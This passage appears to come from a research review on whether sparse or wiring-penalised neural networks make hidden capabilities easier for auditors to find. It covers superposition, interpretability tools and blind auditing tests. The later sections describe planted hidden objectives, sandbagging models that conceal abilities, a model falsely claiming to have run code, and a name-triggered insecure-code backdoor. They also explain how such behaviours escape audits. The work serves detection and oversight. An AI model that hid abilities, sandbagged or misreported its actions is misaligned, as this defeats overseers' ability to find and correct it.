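Large-scale relocation would require many computations to share neurons without too many errors. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes how a network could do this. Its main example starts with a list of features, each present or absent. The network must compute the AND of every pair, which is whether both features are present.

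The obvious solution uses one neuron per pair. The neuron adds the two inputs, subtracts 1 and turns negative results into zero, so it outputs 1 only when both features are present. With 1,000 features there are 499,500 pairs, so the network needs 499,500 neurons.

Hänni's team instead connect each neuron to a random set of inputs. The neuron still subtracts 1, so it becomes active whenever at least two of its inputs are present, and its activation doesn't reveal which ones. The network detects whether A and B are both present by averaging all the neurons connected to both. Suppose there are 20. If only A and B are present, all 20 output 1 and the average is 1. If only A and C are present, only those of the 20 that are also connected to C become active. If there is one such neuron, the average is 0.05, close enough to zero. The method fails when many inputs are present at once, because too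 many neurons become active because of other inputs.

Small errors would build up over many layers, so the design includes extra layers that correct them. With these, a network with 10,000 neurons per layer could carry out a logical computation with about a million features per layer, ignoring logarithmic factors. Those factors could cancel the savings in a small network. The theory covers only features that are on or off, with few on at once. Hänni and colleagues also admit that their way of looking at networks could be "thoroughly confused".

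If real networks do compute this way, switching off one neuron would slightly disturb many computations and destroy none. The auditor would find no small circuit for A and B. Probing could also mislead the auditor. Hänni's team prove that a simple probe can read the ANDs from a wide enough network with random weights, even though nothing in the network uses them.

The obvious network needs one connection of weight 1 to read one pair, while the shared design needs 20 connections of weight 1/20. An L1 penalty is the same for both, but a limit on the number of connections counts 20 instead of 1. A wiring-cost penalty would also tend to be higher for the shared design, because 20 randomly chosen neurons can't all be close to the place that reads them. However, the shared design may need fewer input connections because it has far fewer neurons, so which design has the lower total penalty depends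 on the sizes involved.

### How much room sparse weights leave

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves limits on how far such sharing can go. The proof is based on counting the different tasks a network could perform. For example, if changing only the weights lets a network perform any of the 24 reorderings of four items, the weights must have at least 24 different settings, which takes 5 bits to encode. For 1,000 items, it takes about 8,530 bits. A similar limit holds when the network gives wrong answers for some inputs.

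Applied to a chosen list of ANDs, the argument shows that the information in the weights must grow at least as fast as the number of features times its logarithm. If a layer has n neurons and all n² possible connections, and each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute at most about

$$\frac{n^2}{\log n}$$

features, ignoring a constant factor. For 1,000 neurons this is roughly 100,000 features, or 100 per neuron. A single layer in the design by Hänni's team can exceed this limit, but only because it doesn't have to pack the results back into a few neurons for the next layer.

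Adler and Shavit also describe a network that comes close to the limit. One of its techniques sends both inputs of an AND to the same small set of neurons, and they report that later work found this technique in small networks trained in the usual way.

Another study of the AND problem, *Compressed Computation* (2025), infers from these results that models probably face strong pressure to compress their computation into as few neurons as possible. The bounds alone don't establish this, because they only describe how much computation would fit, and the training loss determines how much of that capacity a network uses.

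Sparse weights lower the limit on how many features a layer can compute. The limit on information applies to any pattern of connections, and Adler and Shavit point out that it restricts how far anyone can sparsify a model without losing what it computes. A sparse layer holds information in both the values and the positions of its nonzero weights. If each of the 1,000 neurons keeps 10 of its 1,000 possible connections, and each weight holds a few bits, the same counting argument gives a limit of about 10 features per neuron instead of about 100.

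This is a good argument for exact sparsity, because sparsity leaves less room for hidden sharing, although it also leaves less room for useful abilities unless the developer makes the network larger. The argument is much weaker for BIMT, whose many small weights can each hold as many bits as a large one. The bounds do not depend on connection length.

### A toy model that was solving another problem

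Some apparent evidence that training produces computation in superposition has not held up. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues presented a toy model with 50 neurons that had to compute a simple function of each of 100 inputs. A network that computed 50 of these functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.083. The trained model had a lower error than that when few inputs were active, so it looked as if each neuron was helping to compute more than one function.

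Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The model's design accidentally mixed a little of the other inputs into each target, and the model lowered its error by learning this mixture. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared. They also took a model trained with the mixture and kept training it without the mixture, and its error immediately rose to the level of the simple solution.

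Bhagat and colleagues have not fully worked out how the model operates, hence the "probably" in their title. Their result shows that a surprisingly low loss is weak evidence that a network is computing in superposition, though it doesn't affect the proofs that such computation is possible.

### Features that became harder to see

The clearest observed case of something like relocation comes from a change to the neurons themselves. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, wanted each neuron in a language model to stand for one feature. They replaced the usual activation function with

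$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1 and gives much larger shares to larger numbers. Multiplying each neuron's value by its share leaves values of 4, 0, 0 and 0 almost unchanged, but shrinks four values of 1 to ¼ each. A feature spread over several neurons therefore loses most of its strength, while one that occupies a single neuron loses little.

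SoLU made neurons much easier to read, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm step after SoLU restored the performance and kept much of the improvement in readability. Evaluators could explain about 60% of the neurons in SoLU models with up to 40 layers, compared with 35% in ordinary models. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%.

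The LayerNorm step may have restored the performance by undoing part of what SoLU did. Suppose a feature sets four of eight neurons to 1 and leaves the others at 0. SoLU shrinks the 1s to about 0.18. LayerNorm then turns the results into four values of 1 and four of −1, as it would have done without SoLU. So the feature looks faint before LayerNorm, where the evaluators examined the neurons, but later layers receive it at full strength.

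One of the researchers looked for signs of this in a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After sorting about a thousand examples, he found that weak activations were much more likely to involve unrelated text after LayerNorm than before it. He knew which examples were which, and he studied only one neuron. But the lost and restored performance also suggests that the model needed features that SoLU had suppressed. Elhage and colleagues warn that looking only at the SoLU activations could give "a false sense that one understands all the features".

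The team also lost confidence in their measure of readability. Evaluators had spent one or two minutes on each neuron and looked only at text that activated it strongly. Later experiments made the team doubt that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activations usually has one at low activations too, especially in a model designed to make the high activations clear.

SoLU doesn't penalize wiring, so this is evidence about how computation relocates in general. Computation in a BIMT network couldn't move this way, because Liu's team removed the normalization layers. Gao's sparse models do have a form of normalization, so their faint activations are worth checking.

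### More information in each connection

Some features still share nodes even when connections are scarce. In the models trained by Gao and colleagues, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also have other functions, particularly in complex tasks. This happens much less than in dense models. The team suggest that a little sharing may be advantageous, or that their models are too narrow. The models' widest layers have thousands of units, while the separate networks researchers use to pull features apart can have millions.

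Even the clearest circuits contain nodes with connections outside the circuit. The four main components of the circuit for closing strings have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket counter uses 4 edges, but its six channels have 283. The unused edges probably serve other tasks, and the circuit diagram doesn't show what they do.

There is also some evidence that each connection carries more information when connections are scarce. When Gao's team restricted nodes to two values, performance generally suffered more in models with fewer nonzero weights than in others of the same total size. This would be expected if losing connections made the remaining signals more detailed. But the results were noisy, and a simpler explanation is possible. Smaller circuits have fewer nodes, so distorting any one of them may do more damage.

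Limiting activations instead of weights can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) trained language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, allowing only a few features from a long, fixed list to reach certain blocks at a time. Each feature could be positive or negative, and for most features the two signs represented unrelated concepts, just as A and B share a neuron in the earlier example. The team solved this by counting each sign as a separate feature, which was easy once they had looked at both.

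### Weights that do nothing useful

Sharing can also make a network appear to do things it doesn't do. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They calculated its virtual weights, each of which is the direct effect of one component on another through the residual channels. For example, every input token has a virtual weight to every token the model could output next.

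The model's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, so there are about 16.8 million direct effects of this kind. All of them pass through 256 channels, and the two matrices that determine them contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training can't set each effect separately. Improving one effect can create another that is useless or harmful, and the researchers call this unwanted effect an interference weight.

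For example, when the model completes the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the correct continuation after the token "IN" is "E". But the largest direct weight from "IN" raises the score for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. The model's other paths lower that score enough to compensate. An auditor who read the weights in order of size would first notice a connection that only makes the predictions worse.

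A weight's size is sometimes informative. For one feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights favour pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But because size can also mislead, Turner, Wu and Batson ranked weights by how much they changed the model's output. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. However, almost half the virtual weights in a random sample helped at least slightly. That leaves tens of millions of helpful weights to explain in a one-layer model, more than its original number of parameters.

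Nobody trained this model with a wiring penalty, and it isn't obvious that one would help. The penalty would apply to the 2.9 million real parameters, but an interference weight is a by-product of many of them, so there is no single connection to delete to remove it.

### When the auditor's tool takes a shortcut

Auditors' tools also use sparsity penalties. A transcoder is a separate network that imitates part of a model using features that are easier to read, and a penalty keeps few of those features active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in one layer can contribute directly to the outputs of later layers.

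*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a test of a cross-layer transcoder on a small logical model whose workings were known in advance. The transcoder could replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations. It matched the model's behaviour but misrepresented how the model produced it, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this error.

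Suppose a model's first layer computes whether A and B are both present, and its second layer combines the result with C. A faithful transcoder needs two active features when A, B and C are all present, one for each step. A transcoder could instead have one first-layer feature for "A, B and C" that produces both layers' outputs directly. It would need another feature for "A and B without C", but the two features are never active together. The penalty applies only to active features, so the one-step version incurs a smaller penalty.

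An auditor who trusted this version would wrongly expect the second layer's result to survive if someone blocked the first layer's. The study also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest very different circuits for the same behaviour.

No computation has moved inside the model in this case. But the example shows that a preference for sparse explanations can favour a false one, so finding a sparse circuit is not by itself evidence that the model works that way.

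### How a wiring price removes hiding places

There is also good reason to think a wiring penalty makes computation easier to find. It tends to remove useless connections, as well as duplicate neurons unless keeping local copies avoids longer wires. Ablation should then be more reliable, because fewer duplicates can take over when an auditor switches off part of the network.

Exact sparsity can also prevent interference. In Turner's model, every token can affect every possible output because they all use the same 256 channels. Suppose a model instead has 2,048 channels, and each token writes to four at random while each output reads from four. A given token and output then have only about a 0.8% chance of sharing a channel, and if they share none, the token's direct effect on that output is exactly zero. Trained connections wouldn't be random, but the calculation shows why a wide network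 with few connections has less accidental interaction.

The measurements partly support this. Gao and colleagues found that as they reduced the number of nonzero weights, activity became concentrated in fewer residual channels at a time. Their circuits also became smaller, as did those Nainani extracted from networks trained with BIMT. Smaller circuits don't rule out relocation, but widespread sharing would tend to make circuits larger, since each feature would involve more nodes.

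A wiring penalty also has the advantage of being fixed. It doesn't change when an auditor switches tools, and it doesn't reward the network for misleading them. An auditor can read the formula, list what it leaves out, and check those places first, including faint activations, both signs of each feature, and the attention links between tokens. Training a network on an auditor's own score is more dangerous because it rewards any change that raises the score, including changes that only make computation harder for the auditor to see.

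None of the studies described so far shows a wiring-cost penalty hiding an ability. This is only mildly reassuring, because the researchers were mostly looking for something else. Nainani, for instance, searched only for two abilities chosen in advance. The evidence that computation can move comes from theory and from networks with other constraints.

Researchers could test for relocation directly in a small network fairly easily. They could train the network on a rare task alongside common ones, repeat the training with increasingly strong wiring penalties, and check each time whether the network still performs the rare task and whether the extracted circuits account for it. If relocation is common, the network should still perform the task over some range of penalties where the circuits no longer explain how. If the task instead keeps its own circuit until the network can no longer perform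 it, an auditor would have better grounds for inferring from a missing circuit that the network lacks the ability.

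## Finding a capability that nobody has named

Researchers who plant a rare task in a network know what to look for, but an auditor usually doesn't. Gao and colleagues extracted each circuit by starting with a chosen task, such as closing a string, and using a program to search for the nodes that perform it. An audit also has to find abilities that no one thought to test, and the auditor has no task to give the program for those.

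### What a named task leaves out

A circuit found for a named task may do more than that task. Researchers usually collect examples of a task, score how much each connection matters to each example, average the scores and keep the connections that score highest. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) points out that this method assumes the model handles every example in the same way.

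They tested the assumption by mixing two tasks in equal parts: addition and recalling which object is in which box. A circuit scores 1 if it does a task as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than the model with every part ablated. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a circuit extracted from additions alone scored 0.92 on additions and −0.17 on boxes. A circuit extracted from boxes alone scored 0.12 on additions and 0.60 on boxes. The circuit extracted from the mixture scored 0.92 on additions and 0.70 on boxes. It combined two mechanisms, but nobody could tell this from its scores. If some of an auditor's examples happen to trigger a second ability, the auditor could explain both as one.

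A circuit can also cover less than the name of its task suggests. Rai and colleagues compared circuits for 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive versions of a sentence. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 pairs. In one model, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that object and 0.27 on the eighth.

Some methods need less guidance. Rai's team sort the examples by which connections matter for each one before extracting any circuits. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, Cho, Roh and Kim (2026) have the model continue a prompt many times, then group the continuations by their meaning and by how the model appears to have produced them, so nobody has to choose the output in advance. Both methods still need someone to supply the text, and neither can reveal an ability that the text never triggers.

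### Counting the edges

Coverage is the share of a network's working parts that an explanation accounts for, so it also shows how much is left unexplained. Edges are natural to count in a sparse model because nearly all possible connections are exactly zero. For the circuits they explained by hand, Gao and colleagues report how many edges connect the main components to the rest of the model.

| Circuit | Edges in the explanation | Edges of the components | Coverage |
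|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 9 | 41 | 22% |
| Counting brackets, six main channels | 4 | 283 | at most 1.4% |
| Counting brackets, with the omitted parts | 4 | 1,500 | at most 0.3% |

The team's simplified account of the bracket counter leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which add 1,217 edges.

The team use these counts to judge whether someone could have found each circuit without examples of its task. That person would have to start from a component and follow its edges without knowing which ones belong together. The team are optimistic about the string circuit, where there are only 41 edges to follow. They think it would be difficult to make progress on the bracket counter. They think a third circuit, which has 100 edges and tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, may also be hard to understand without examples.

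An explanation with low coverage can still be correct. An auditor could raise the coverage by explaining the tasks that use the other edges, but doing this by hand would take too long. At one circuit of about ten edges a day, a model with a million nonzero weights would take 100,000 days.

Even very high coverage could leave room for a hidden capability. If an auditor had explained 99.9% of a million edges, the other 1,000 would be enough for more than a hundred circuits the size of the one that closes strings. Coverage also counts every edge equally, whether or not it affects anything an auditor cares about.

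### Explaining one weight at a time

An auditor can also start with a weight and look for where it matters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) describes a program that does this automatically. The program sets one weight to zero, runs the model on a body of text and records where its predictions change. It collects the places that account for 90% of the change, with eight tokens of context on each side, and gives them to a language model, which writes 100 candidate descriptions of what they have in common. Each description is a short piece of Python code that tests whether it applies at a given token.

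The program then checks each description by restoring the weight in some places and leaving it at zero in the rest. Recovery measures how much of the damage disappears when the weight works only where the description applies:

$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{loss with the weight restored there} - \text{original loss}}{\text{loss with the weight at zero everywhere} - \text{original loss}}$$

Inverse is the same calculation with the weight restored only where the description does not apply. A good description has high recovery and low inverse.

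Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. With the weight restored only where the description applies, the loss is 0.0002 above the original, so recovery is 0.8. With the weight restored everywhere else instead, the loss is 0.0008 above the original, so inverse is 0.2. A description passes if its recovery is at least 0.75 and its inverse is at most 0.25.

A description that applied to every token would get a perfect recovery of 1 and an inverse of 0 without explaining anything about the weight. The program therefore rejects any description that applies to more than half the tokens. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim call this limit a coverage cap, where "coverage" means the share of the text a description applies to, not the share of the network an explanation accounts for. A random description within the limit should score at most about 0.5 for recovery.

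They tested two sparse models, one from Gao's team and one from Jacob Drori's replication. They also tested two dense models, one from Drori with the same design as his sparse model, and Pythia-70m, a small general language model.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's team, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
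| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The figures are shares of the nonzero weights sampled. A description counted as robust only if it passed reliably on average over ten further samples of text. This stricter test matters most for the dense models, where many descriptions had passed by luck.

Two abstracts for this work report different rates. The abstract *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which are the rates for a single sample of new text. The full paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The robust rates are the safest to use because they depend least on which text the researchers sampled.

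The gap between sparse and dense models is convincing because it persisted when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim changed the pass mark, the number of candidate descriptions and the language model that wrote them. The pass rates are less certain, since changing that language model moved them by up to about 30 percentage points. They also cover only the blocks that process each token separately, not the attention weights.

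Sparsity also leaves an auditor with far fewer weights to explain, which these percentages don't show. About 98% of the weights in Drori's sparse model are zero, so only about 20 of every 1,000 possible weights are nonzero, and about 18 of those lack a robust description. In the dense model, about 985 of every 1,000 lack one. However, each unexplained weight in the sparse model probably has a larger effect on the model's output.

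### What the unexplained weights could hide

About 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from the better sparse model have no robust description. Some may have a simple purpose that the descriptions can't express, because most descriptions test only one token or its immediate neighbours. One weight in the circuit for closing strings scored −0.98 when the description could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when it could also refer to tokens up to eight positions back. A weight that depended on the topic of a whole page would probably have no robust description. Other weights may serve several features at once through superposition, or have effects too small to describe.

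The auditor can't rule out that some of these weights support an ability nobody has named. The method is least likely to explain the weights behind rare abilities, because removing them hardly changes the average loss. Robust descriptions were most common among weights whose removal raised the loss by at least 0.0001, and about a quarter of those weights had one. If the input that triggers an ability never appears in the sample, removing a weight behind that ability may have no measurable effect.

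A description that passes can also miss a rare ability. Suppose a weight has two functions. Losing the common one would raise the average loss by 0.001, and losing the rare one would add only 0.000005. A description of the common function alone would account for about 99.5% of the increase in loss and pass easily. The auditor would then count the weight as explained without having found the rare function.

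Testing weights separately can also miss what they do together. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied a neuron that responds to verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights. They profiled the 20 with the largest effects and found that the other 66 had effects too small to measure in their sample. Removing all 66 at once might have a larger effect.

An auditor can also know when a weight matters without knowing what it does, as Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim acknowledge. One weight in the model from Gao's team matters when the current token is "import" or "from", the words that load other software into a Python program. That description had a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. An auditor who read it would know to look at import statements, but not whether the weight helps the model name the right software or something malicious.

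To close this gap, an auditor would need an upper limit on how much the unexplained parts could do, including on unfamiliar inputs. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for such limits with renormalisation, a set of methods physicists use to work out which fine details they can safely ignore. The paper sets out a research agenda and doesn't yet provide a limit that an auditor could use.

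### Planting a behaviour and asking others to find it

Without such a limit, the most direct evidence comes from blind tests, in which one group plants a behaviour and another tries to find it. In an early example, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective related to exploiting its reward system. *AuditBench* reports that three of four teams found it. Auditors can therefore sometimes find a behaviour nobody has named to them, but a test with four teams and one model is too small to show how often they would succeed.

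*AuditBench* makes the test repeatable by using an AI agent as the auditor. The benchmark has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, and the agent investigates each model 16 times with each set of tools. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool, which used a second AI to generate many different openings for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%.

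This scoring is generous because the agent may submit ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. Every model has a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

The game in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* included three harmless models and two sandbagging ones. The team that built the models gave some of them harmless oddities, such as too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors. In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. They missed one of the sandbagging models and accused all three harmless ones. One of those three was a copy of the small model they were using as a trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

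In the second phase, the auditors could train each model on correct examples. A single example brought out the concealed ability of the sandbagging model they had missed in the first phase. But they now cleared the other sandbagging model, which they had not had time to train on the relevant task. They therefore missed one of the two sandbagging models in each phase, while the number of harmless models they wrongly accused fell from all three to two. Training was the most useful method, but it sometimes improved harmless models too.

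A newer method uses training to look for a suspected behaviour when its trigger is unknown. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of the behaviour but let only a small, random share of the trainable weights change (*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*). A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that must learn it from scratch.

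Kane and colleagues tried this on a version of Qwen, a family of open language models, that sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. When only 5% of the trainable weights could change, the model's score for this behaviour was 64% of its score after full training. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an extensive search had not found in the model. The method also distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the model they came from, using examples that were related to the planted behaviour but did not match it. The auditor therefore still has to guess the behaviour, but an approximate guess may be enough. Kane and colleagues have not compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

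### Planted behaviours may be too easy to find

Success on planted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected surprising behaviours that nobody had planted in language models. One model misstated the range of a function that generates random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The misleading names of the function's inputs caused the error. When the researchers changed them from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

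The team then asked an AI agent to predict whether changes like this would alter a model's behaviour. The agent did no better with any of three tools that read activations than it did by reading the conversation alone, although all three had helped to find planted behaviours in earlier tests. The cause and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tools' output, but the link between them almost never did. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that finding the link may require access to weights or circuits. Sparse wiring might help with this, but they did not test it.

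How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easy it is to detect. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often, but the quirks still differed greatly in how easy they were to detect from the models' internals. They were often harder to find when mixed into a stage of the model's original training than when added afterwards, and usually much harder to find in a fresh model trained to imitate one that had the quirk.

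None of these tests used a network trained with sparse weights or a wiring-cost penalty, and no published blind test appears to have done so. The hope that such networks would be easier to audit for unknown abilities is therefore untested.

### A fair test

A fair test would need at least three kinds of network: dense ones with no penalty, ones with an L1 penalty, and ones with a wiring-cost penalty. If auditors found hidden behaviours equally often in the last two, making the penalty depend on distance would not have helped them. Small language models would take little enough compute to train many times, which matters because two networks trained by the same method can differ.

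For each method, researchers might train 40 networks from different random starting weights and plant a rare behaviour in 20 of them. For example, a network might write insecure code only when a comment contains a particular name. The training examples of this behaviour should be part of the original training data, to avoid the problem that Szablewski's team found. Some of the other 20 networks should have harmless oddities, so that auditors can't succeed by flagging anything unusual.

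The networks would also need to be equally capable, or auditors might do better on the penalized ones only because those can do less. The researchers could make the penalized networks larger until all three kinds had the same loss on ordinary text. Since average loss barely reflects rare abilities, they should also use the trigger to check that each planted behaviour survived training and appears about equally often. If the penalty has removed a behaviour, that network should be counted as clean, because otherwise an auditor who correctly found nothing would appear to have missed something.

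The auditors should not know what the researchers planted or how many networks contain it. Some should see the wiring, while others get the same amount of time but see only inputs and outputs. This comparison is necessary because the best *AuditBench* tools didn't use the models' internals. Each auditor should have to name the behaviour and its trigger, and every wrong accusation should count as a false alarm.

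The test should report misses and false alarms separately, because both affect how much a clean result lowers the chance that a network has a hidden behaviour. Suppose auditors miss 5 of the 20 planted behaviours and wrongly flag 10 of the 20 clean networks. If 1% of networks in use have a hidden behaviour, auditors checking 10,000 networks at those rates would flag 75 of the 100 that have one and 4,950 of the 9,900 that don't. Only 1.5% of the flagged networks would have a hidden behaviour. A network that passed would still have a 0.5% chance of having one, compared with 1% before the audit.

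Twenty planted behaviours per method would be enough to reveal a large difference between methods but not to show that audits are reliable. Even if the auditors found all 20, the true miss rate could be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 1%, they would have to find about 300 planted behaviours without missing any. With AI agents as auditors, that may be practical for small networks, but few developers could afford to train hundreds of large language models for this.
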